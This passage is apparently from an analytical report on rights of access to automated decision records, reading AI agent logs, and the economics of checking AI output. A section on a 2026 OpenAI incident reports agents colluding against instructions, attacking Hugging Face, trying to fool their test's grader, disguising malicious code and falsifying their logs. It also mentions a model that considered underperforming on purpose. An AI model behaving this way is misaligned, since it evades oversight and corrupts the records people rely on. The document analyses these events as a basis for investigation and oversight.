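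The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in clinical testing. It also recommends that the software show the relevant patient information and flag anything missing or unusual. For example, a program that recommends a lower dose because of poor kidney function could show the test result it used and its date, so a doctor might notice that the result is two years old.

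The revision made one part of the exemption easier to meet. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. This makes sense, but a doctor who sees a single option has less to compare it with, so it is more important that they can check the patient data.

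The test requires that a doctor be able to review the basis, but a busy doctor may not do so. Software can also show the kidney result without linking to the laboratory's report. Still, the exemption has an advantage over the AI Act's general duty of oversight, because it gives developers a commercial reason to make their software checkable. Developers who don't may have to go through device regulation.

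### How far each right reaches

The rights differ most in whether they give a person access to the records behind a decision. The table lists what each right guarantees, though an organisation may choose to provide more.

| Rule | Who can use it | Original records | Model inputs | Description of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to personal data | Person affected | Sometimes, if still held | Yes, where they are personal data | No |
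| GDPR, logic of an automated decision | Person affected | No | Which data mattered | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | No | Not expressly | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumer | No | Yes, the credit file | Main factors behind a score |
| AI Act, logging | Developers and users of the system | Not generally | Only for some biometric systems | No, a record of events |
| FDA exemption | Health professional | Not expressly | Relevant patient data | Yes |

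The GDPR's general right of access comes closest to what the Horizon subpostmasters needed, but it might not have been enough. It covers only data about the person making the request, and a software fault affecting thousands of branches could have caused a branch's shortfall. A subpostmaster would have needed Fujitsu's fault records as well as their own transactions.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that if they disclose how a system works, competitors can copy it. SAS, for example, had a real interest in protecting software it had developed and sold to school districts. But people can often check the most important facts without seeing the software. A borrower who finds another person's loan in their credit file can show that the entry is wrong without the scoring formula.

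This is less helpful when the suspected error is in the calculation. Austrian law generally let companies refuse access if it would compromise a trade secret. The EU court rejected such a blanket exclusion in CK's case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see.

This seems a fair compromise, but it works only if the court can understand what it receives. In Houston, an expert with access to some of the code still could not reproduce the scores. A court would probably need the full code, the data and money for an expert, which is a lot to arrange for a dispute over a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's first ruling for CK and the EU court's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Austria.

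Public bodies can avoid much of this by negotiating access before they buy a system. Houston agreed to use scores it could not check itself, then told teachers it did not have the information they wanted. Its contract could have let an independent auditor rerun the calculation under a duty of confidentiality. If a vendor refuses such terms, Smith's remedy of not using the scores to dismiss people seems right, because the teachers had no say in the contract.

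### Other people's privacy

Records about one person often contain information about others. A child welfare file, for example, may identify the neighbour who called the hotline. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, but the EU court has held that this should not be a reason to withhold everything. An office can usually remove the neighbour's name and disclose the rest, although in a small village the details of the call might still reveal who made it.

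The problem is harder when a score depends on comparisons with other people. A Houston teacher could not verify her score without the test results of students across the state, and the Austrian expert wanted CK to see a list of other people's scores. Removing names would help, but a teacher might still recognise a student from an unusual set of marks. The EU court would again have the company give the data to a regulator or court. That protects the other people better, but the person affected has to trust someone else to check the data.

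### Gaming

Agencies also worry that people who know how a system works will manipulate it. If welfare recipients learn that having no plan to find work raises their fraud score, some may invent a plan. This is a good argument for keeping some details secret, particularly the exact threshold for an investigation. It applies most strongly to the kind of explanation the EU court suggested for CK, because people who are told how different data would change the result could use that information to decide what to fake.

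The risk of gaming is a much weaker argument against showing people their own records. A benefit recipient can't change last year's payslips by reading them, and a subpostmaster who saw the transactions behind a shortfall would not have learned how to steal from the Post Office. In some cases, such as when a file reveals an ongoing investigation, an agency may need to delay access until it has secured the evidence. Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. A lender benefits if a borrower learns that missed payments lower their score and starts paying on time.

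## Reading the logs of AI agents

The right to see an AI agent's records is of little use when they are too long to read, as they often are. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to pursue a goal. One run can take thousands of steps and fill a log with millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. People therefore tend to judge agents by a score or have another AI model read the logs for them.

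### What a log contains

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Suppose an airline uses an agent to deal with customers, and someone asks to cancel a flight. The log would contain:

- Inputs: everything the agent received before it started, including the customer's message, the cancellation policy, its developers' instructions and a list of the tools it could use.
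- Execution: a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning, uses a tool (to look up the booking, for instance), gets back a result or an error message, and reasons about what to do next. The loop ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost.
- Outputs: the agent's final answer and, in a test, the grader's rules and decision.

The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the test's designer, the agent's developer and the company behind the model may each have added instructions.

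Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing agents, usually reduce an agent's work on a task to a pass or a fail. This makes agents easy to rank, but a pass-or-fail result holds at most one bit of information. Kirgis and colleagues imagine two coding agents that fail the same task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting a whole branch of the project's code. Both score zero, so a company choosing between them would need the logs to find out which one deleted the branch.

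### How a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and identified three threats to the credibility of benchmark scores.

A score may misstate what an agent can do. Some agents score too high because they find the answers online, or because the project they are supposed to repair still includes a later version with the bug fixed. Others score too low because of a fault in the test. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10 percent just by installing missing software packages.

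Even an accurate measure of ability may not predict how useful an agent will be at work. Kirgis and colleagues cite research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a popular coding benchmark.

A score can hide dangerous or costly behaviour. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes an agent in a simulated booking that had a budget of $1,000 and charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. A pass/fail test would give it the same zero as an agent that declined to book anything. A passing score can hide problems too. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model considered doing badly on purpose before it answered honestly, and a reader could learn this only from its reasoning.

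Kirgis and colleagues recommend four principles for anyone analysing logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. Someone looking for agents that delete databases should try to miss as few cases as possible, since a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. Someone estimating how a behaviour affects success has to limit both kinds of error.
2. Check that the logs include what the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke its instructions from a log that leaves them out.
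3. Write down a procedure for labelling the behaviour, then compare the labels with human judgments, preferably on logs that nobody used to develop the procedure.
4. Work out how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions about its effect.

Kapoor and colleagues' data shows why the last principle matters. On a benchmark of scientific programming, 98 percent of failed runs and all successful runs included an error in using a tool, so the presence of such an error doesn't explain why runs failed. On a benchmark about reproducing published research, agents ran into an obstacle in the test environment in 40 percent of failed runs and 11 percent of successful ones. This difference is better evidence that the obstacles contributed to failure, although harder tasks might also have had more of them.

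### A benchmark with faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their principles on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer service conversations. One model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up bookings, make changes and follow the airline's policy. An airline needs an agent that gets this right every time, so the usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent would succeed at a task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

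C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task has a success rate of 80 percent but a pass^5 of 22 percent, because only 56 of the 252 ways to pick five of those attempts contain no failure. The benchmark score is the average of pass^k over all tasks.

Across 13 models, the average pass^5 was 20.8 percent. The logs showed that half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy prohibited it. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When Kirgis and colleagues dropped these 25 tasks, the average rose to 40.0 percent. By this comparison, the original score had understated the agents' reliability by nearly half.

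The two averages cover different tasks, though. An average of 40.0 percent on the sound half and 20.8 percent overall implies only about 1.6 percent on the faulty half. Dropping tasks that agents fail will always raise a score, so the result depends on whether those tasks were faulty or just hard. It's reasonable to worry that they were just hard, because the researchers began their search with tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time. But they also checked the tasks by hand, and a team at Amazon that had reviewed the same benchmark flagged 20 of the same 25. The agents' performance on corrected versions remains unknown.

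The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers may well push harder than the simulated ones, so an airline that chose an agent by score alone could lose a lot of money.

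Kapoor and colleagues found a fault in the same benchmark that would have inflated agents' scores. The benchmark's official software includes an agent whose prompt contains sample conversations. After spending about $1,000 testing models with this agent, the researchers analyzed the logs and found that some of the samples came from the test itself. They threw out all the results. Because the samples were in the agent's inputs, the researchers might have missed the leak if they had logged only its actions.

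### When a model reads the logs

Kapoor and colleagues' project produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs from 21,730 runs. One person reading at a typical speed would need about 60 working years to read them. The researchers instead used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that a person describes.

The description takes the form of a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows the behaviour. Researchers usually start with a broad question, read some examples and add conditions as they find cases that the question handles badly. To find the faulty airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues had models work through these steps:

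1. If the agent passed the task, stop.
2. If it clearly broke the airline's written policy, stop, because the failure was its own.
3. If it ignored the customer's main requirements, stop for the same reason.
4. Look for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or database, or an instruction with more than one reasonable meaning.
5. If one of these best explains the failure, flag the task and cite the evidence in the log.

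The model's labels are derived results, so someone who reads only the labels can't tell whether the model misread the log. The last step requires citations, which help because a person can go straight to the passage behind a flag.

A person can estimate how trustworthy the flags are by checking a sample. Here, precision is the share of flagged logs that really show the behaviour, and recall is the share of all logs with the behaviour that the model flagged. Kirgis and colleagues could measure both because there were only 50 tasks to check. They compared two models, and the Amazon team, with their own list of 25 faulty tasks:

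| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | On the list | Not on the list | Faulty tasks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms, so they are useful for a first pass if a person reviews the flags. Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also flagged the four extra tasks that the Amazon team considered faulty. Checking one model with another is even less reliable, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks and so must have agreed on at least four that were not on the list.

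Precision is fairly easy to estimate across thousands of logs, but recall is not. Kapoor and colleagues checked three samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs by hand and confirmed between 87 and 100 percent of the flags. They did not measure missed cases, because finding one can require reading an entire long log.

A person can estimate how many cases a model missed by reading a random sample of the logs it did not flag. Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 logs for a behaviour, and a person who checks 50 of the flags confirms 45. This suggests that about 180 flags are right. The person then reads 100 of the 9,800 unflagged logs and finds one with the behaviour. If the sample is typical, the model missed about 98 cases, and its recall is 180 out of 278, or 65 percent. Finding two would have lowered the estimate to 48 percent, and finding none would have raised it to 100 percent. A useful estimate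 for a rare behaviour therefore requires a much larger sample.

One objection is that someone now has to evaluate the evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can read logs well even if it is an unreliable agent. This is convincing when the rubric is precise and the evidence is in one place, but less so when the model has to piece together what hundreds of agents were doing, as investigators at OpenAI had to in the summer of 2026.

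### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit specified flaws in software. Developers had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had tasks impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program.

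The agents believed that this program would read their logs and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the logs for cheating, so an agent could have passed by submitting an answer it had obtained by cheating, and someone who saw only the score would have thought it had succeeded.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings from six days on the company's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked with about 1,300 logs, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and with the agents' messages to each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

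The researchers had planned to stay for only two days, and the first sets of logs would have given them a poor basis for conclusions. OpenAI had selected about 285 logs by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, the company used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. It supplied about 1,200 logs this way, some of which were also in the earlier sets.

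Wijk and colleagues tested how complete this larger set was by comparing it with a separate record. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI model look for the agent that sent each one. It found the exact step for 93 messages and the likely agent for another six. This suggests that the set included nearly all the agents that mattered, although parts of many logs were missing. The check is a good model for other investigations, because no one can tell from the logs alone which logs are missing.

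The researchers estimate that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the logs, which strengthens the case for keeping tamper-evident logs outside an agent's control.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. Its agents ran 12 searches across the full set of logs, each for a behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and then wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Wijk and colleagues tried to verify the important findings, but the messages made little sense without their context and the analyses were long and confusing, so they had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it.

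The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

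GPT-5.6 Sol also had something close to a conflict of interest, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. However, no person could have read that much in six days, and the researchers say they understood the incident far faster with AI than they could have without it.

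The press focused on this dependence. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the investigators' warning that it could weaken their findings. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treated the case as a test of whether people can counter a rogue AI with other AI, and concluded that the approach had not worked well enough. That seems too pessimistic, because the model helped three people reconstruct a very complicated event. But it is fair to say that they could not have detected a model that was deliberately misleading them. Having another developer's model read some of the logs would have been a sensible precaution, since it would be less likely to share the first model's biases.

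### The terms of access

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models were involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. Nearly all the logs came from a single week. The researchers were not to examine:

- earlier incidents during training, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
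- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced it
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes

They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents either, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could read what it had done but not test how it would behave if the situation changed.

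OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report, which readers cannot verify. METR had accepted tighter terms for an earlier review of how OpenAI tested one of its open models for misuse. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit that review for OpenAI's approval.

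Critics argued that three people and six days were too few for an incident of this size, and that the agreed questions left out the most important ones, such as where the behaviour came from. Some denied that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI controlled the data, could edit the result and could decide whether to invite the same people next time. They wanted an investigation more like those for air accidents, in which the airline does not choose the questions.

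The researchers concede part of the last point. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and consider the investigation an excellent precedent. They also say they are less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

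The restrictions on scope seem more serious than the right to redact. The report contains plenty of detail embarrassing to OpenAI, and the company twice supplied more data when the researchers pointed out gaps. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence about what the agents did that week. But it can't show whether similar things happened at other times, which a customer or regulator would probably most want to know.

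No law required OpenAI to admit the researchers or publish this level of detail. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that the company did both voluntarily. METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder, a news site.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. The company signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

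### Who may read a model's reasoning

An agent's reasoning is often the most revealing part of its log, because the agent may write down what it intends to do before acting. Wijk and colleagues could read this reasoning in full. In one search, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning from the scoring program, and it found no evidence of any. This is mildly reassuring about the reliability of the reasoning as a record, though the search could have missed some cases.

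The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the published version, citing its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers can't check whether these paraphrases are fair.

Ordinary users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and withheld the full reasoning, partly because rivals could use the full text to train their own models. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for safety. Training it to look acceptable might have taught the model to hide its intentions, so OpenAI avoided that training, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

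Other companies have tried both approaches, and they can change their policies with any new model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 with the full reasoning visible. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next month, but with Claude 4 in May 2025 it began to summarise longer passages and told developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Google replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries the same month. Developers complained that they could no longer use the reasoning to work out why a prompt had failed, much as Claude Code's users later complained about missing file names.

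The safety argument is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to please readers, but it doesn't require hiding the reasoning from everyone outside the company. The commercial argument is stronger against publishing the reasoning than against showing it to an investigator bound by confidentiality, as OpenAI did here.

A business that uses an agent can keep some of the record whatever the developer decides. When an airline's agent looks up a booking or issues a refund, the request usually passes through the airline's own systems, which can store it along with the result. The airline could then see which booking the agent opened and how much it paid out. But to find out why the agent approved a refund that its policy ruled out, the airline might need reasoning that only the developer can read.

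## The cost of checking and how much to check

An airline that stores its agent's logs gets little from them until someone reads them, and the reading usually costs more than the storage. Access has five main costs:

- Storage: text takes up very little space. The 2.5 billion tokens of agent logs that Kapoor and colleagues collected would fit in about 10 gigabytes, at roughly four characters a token. A few hours of body-camera video can take up as much.
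- Engineering: somebody has to build the links and screens, and answers with sources take longer to produce. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI models on document tasks from financial services. A plain answer took 9.7 seconds, an answer with sources and a stated confidence took 11.9, and one that the model then checked against the document took 22.1.
- Access control: staff have to decide who may open each record and remove other people's details. The organisation also takes on privacy and liability risks, which are hard to price.
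- Staff time: people have to read the records, and this cost grows with every result they check.
- Slower decisions: work waits while someone checks it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where, in 2026, a tenth of the code changes that got a written human review took more than about 73 hours to complete.

### Staff time for 10,000 results

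In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people checked AI answers about news articles. At the speeds they measured, checking 10,000 results would take about 127 hours with full documents, 92 with retrieved passages and 71 with AI explanations. At the participants' pay of $12 an hour, checking with full documents would cost about $1,500. A lawyer or doctor would cost far more per hour and would often have a longer document to read.

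The fastest method is not the most efficient way to find errors. The table assumes that 1 percent of the 10,000 results are wrong and that people accept right and wrong results at the rates estimated earlier from the experiment.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total checking time | 127 hours | 92 hours | 71 hours |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 74 | 81 | 40 |
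| Checking time per error caught | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Correct results rejected | 900 | 1,600 | 200 |

Explanations save 56 hours compared with the full article, but people catch so few errors with them that each error takes about as long to find. Passages do best, although staff would also have to deal with 1,600 false alarms. Opening the full article to settle each false alarm would add about 20 hours. The real figures could well be worse, because 30 percent of the answers in the experiment were wrong and people may pay less attention when errors are rare.

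### When one check pays

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p·d·L > c

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. If false alarms are expensive, c should also include their expected cost.

Suppose a program sorts customers' emails by department and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Each misdirected email costs $1 because someone has to forward it. A check costs 15 cents per email and catches 90 percent of the errors, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $1, or 4.5 cents, per email. That is less than the check costs, so the company should skip it and let staff forward the misdirected emails.

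Robodebt is a high-stakes example, with unlawful debts averaging roughly $4,070 a person. Suppose an officer needed two hours, costing $100, to get and read someone's payslips, and would catch 90 percent of false debts. If one debt in five was false, each check would save an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $4,070, or about $730. Checking would save more than it cost as long as more than about 3 percent of debts were false.

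The officer could instead compare the debt with the annual total from the tax office, which might take a minute and cost $1. But an honest student and a cashier who misreported can have the same total, so this check would catch none of the debts that averaging had wrongly created. With d at zero, even a $1 check wastes money, and it may do harm by making people think someone has verified the debt.

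Even thorough checks can have a low detection rate (d). The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line, then estimates statistically how much its examiners missed. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, this correction raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If that is right, examiners find only about half of the missing money. The IRS had not investigated why they miss the rest.

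How much to check also depends on whose losses count. A false debt was a serious loss to the person who received it, but the officials running Robodebt counted it as money saved. If an agency includes only its own losses in L, it may conclude that checks are a waste of money even when they would spare the public a great deal of harm.

### How long to spend on a check

People can raise d by checking for longer, but each extra minute tends to achieve less. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reflects this in a model where deeper checking, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, costs progressively more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects:

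d = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here t is the time spent checking, and m is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If m is 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches 63 percent of errors, a ten-minute check 86 percent, and a fifteen-minute check 95 percent.

In Lijo's example, an error takes ten hours to sort out if it gets through and ten minutes to fix if it is caught in time, so catching it saves 590 minutes. At the start of a check, each minute has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there. If the AI is wrong with probability p, each of these minutes saves p × 590/5 minutes on average. That is more than the minute spent if p is above 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the AI is wrong less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves.

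Above that threshold, the model implies that checking is worthwhile until the chance of an undetected error in the result falls to 0.85 percent. Someone who checks for the ideal time therefore leaves errors in the same share of results whether the AI is wrong 2 percent or 20 percent of the time. A better AI saves them time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, at least until it is good enough that they can stop checking. Making errors quicker to find does improve accuracy, which is a good economic argument for provenance links. If these links to the source cut m to 2.5 minutes, the share of results with undetected errors would halve to about 0.42 percent.

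Trusting the AI too much seems to save time until the errors surface. In the same example, suppose the AI is wrong at least 8.5 percent of the time and someone believes it is ten times as accurate as it is. They spend about 12 fewer minutes per task on checking and repairs, but the errors they miss leave them or someone else 33.5 minutes worse off overall.

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers that could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. Reviewers told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate checked seven fewer figures than those told the true rate. They passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none for those told the true rate. But the reviewers tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change, and people might behave differently from both.

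### Random audits

An organisation that can't check every result can check a random sample to find out how often the system is wrong. If a share p of results are wrong, one random check finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows how many checks this requires.

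| Share of results that are wrong | For a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the number of random checks needed is about 3 divided by the error rate. Conversely, if 299 random checks find no errors, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 of the AI's drafts and find no errors to establish that it is accurate enough to leave unchecked. A new version of the model could have a different error rate, so the count should start again.

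The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many results there are, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A hospital with 10,000 notes and one with 10 million both need about 299 checks. These would take less than four hours at the speed of people reading full articles in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only a fraction d of the errors, p becomes p·d. With d at one half, the number of checks needed at a 1 percent error rate doubles to 598. A careless audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the system is accurate.

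An audit also does little for the people whose results nobody checked. If 1 percent of 10,000 notes are wrong, checking 299 will probably correct about three errors and leave about 97. Audits are most useful for finding faults that affect many cases, such as a scribe that often confuses two drugs, because the hospital can then correct the cause.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same arithmetic to audits of people. They propose that auditors question AI developers about work their AI tools produced, to test whether anyone understands it. If 25 percent of projects would fail, 17 random audits per quarter would almost certainly reveal a failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it would take 90. Because each audit involves a ninety-minute interview, that many would take a lot of time, so they recommend choosing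 some projects because of warning signs, such as little human review, and others at random.

### Random and targeted checks

Targeted checks usually find more errors for the same effort. A reviewer might start with low-confidence results, unusual cases, or disputed decisions. With a fixed budget, it is best to start with the checks expected to prevent the most loss for the resources they use. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) derives a version of this rule for checks that use equal resources, ranking them by how much each one reduces the expected error.

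To follow such an order, reviewers need some indication of which results are doubtful. Ahuja tested whether a model's stated confidence was good enough for this. He used half of the cases to set a confidence level below which a person would check the answer, and the other half to see how many errors remained. People had to check everything when they had no sources or stated confidence, but with them they could check 49 percent of the output and keep the remaining errors within 1 percent in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task.

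In the other three, too many errors were in answers the model was confident about. In summaries of long documents, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong claims barely better than chance. The study was small and used mostly artificial documents, so the 49 percent may not apply elsewhere.

Agreement between several models can mislead in the same way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* includes a setting in which nine AI models vote on each case. In nine cases out of ten, each model has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. In the remaining tenth, something misleads all the models, and each has a 90 percent chance of being wrong. With these numbers, a five-to-four verdict is wrong about 21 percent of the time and a unanimous one about 24 percent. A reviewer who checked only close votes would miss all the unanimous mistakes.

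Disputes have their own blind spot, because many people never complain, as Robodebt's pilots showed.

The IRS uses both kinds of check. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), by researchers who worked with the agency, reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, along with others that seem likely to understate the tax owed. The random audits show how much tax people underpay overall and reveal new ways of underpaying. They also supply the training data for a model that selects returns for targeted audits. If the IRS trained that model only on returns it already suspected, it would learn little about the people it was missing. Rotterdam ran this risk when it trained each new welfare model on the results of recent investigations.

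Henderson and colleagues used past audit data to simulate what would happen if the IRS always audited the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. This did well at finding unpaid tax but gave badly biased estimates of the total owed. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. Random audits burden honest taxpayers, who must undergo a detailed examination for the sake of better statistics. Checking a medical note against its transcript puts no such burden on the patient, so hospitals have less reason to avoid random checks.

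An organisation can combine the two kinds of check if it counts them separately. Suppose a system marks 1,000 of its 10,000 results as uncertain. Staff check all of these and find 80 errors, then check a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find three. Scaling up, as with the unflagged agent logs, gives about 90 errors among the 9,000 and 170 altogether, or 1.7 percent. Dividing the 83 errors found by the 1,300 checks would overstate the rate at 6.4 percent. Without the random checks, staff would not know that more than half of the errors were probably among the unmarked results. The estimate of 90 is based on only three errors, though, and the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 260.

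### When output grows faster than reviewers

AI can increase the amount of work to check without adding people to check it. He and colleagues studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

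The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But if doubling the load halves the time spent on each change, reviewers will miss more errors. Under the search formula with an m of 5 minutes, cutting a check from ten minutes to five raises the share of errors missed from 14 to 37 percent. If there are also twice as many changes,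 about five times as many errors get through.

Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more changes skipped written human review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may have a harder time.

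Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25 percent used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. This is a sensible use of limited time, but reviewers may then miss whatever the AI misses.

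### Automated checks and human samples

As systems improve, there is a good case for letting automated checks replace most manual ones. People can't keep up with the volume, and below some error rate they are more useful doing other work. People also make mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels are unreliable because people are biased and often disagree, and that AI checkers trained on those labels inherit the same faults. Ahuja found a mistake in his own answer key. It had caused two models to be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and a third to look perfect because it gave the same wrong answer as the key.

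However, an automated checker makes errors too, and its own output doesn't show how many. Suppose it flags a share F of results, including a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the right ones. Then:

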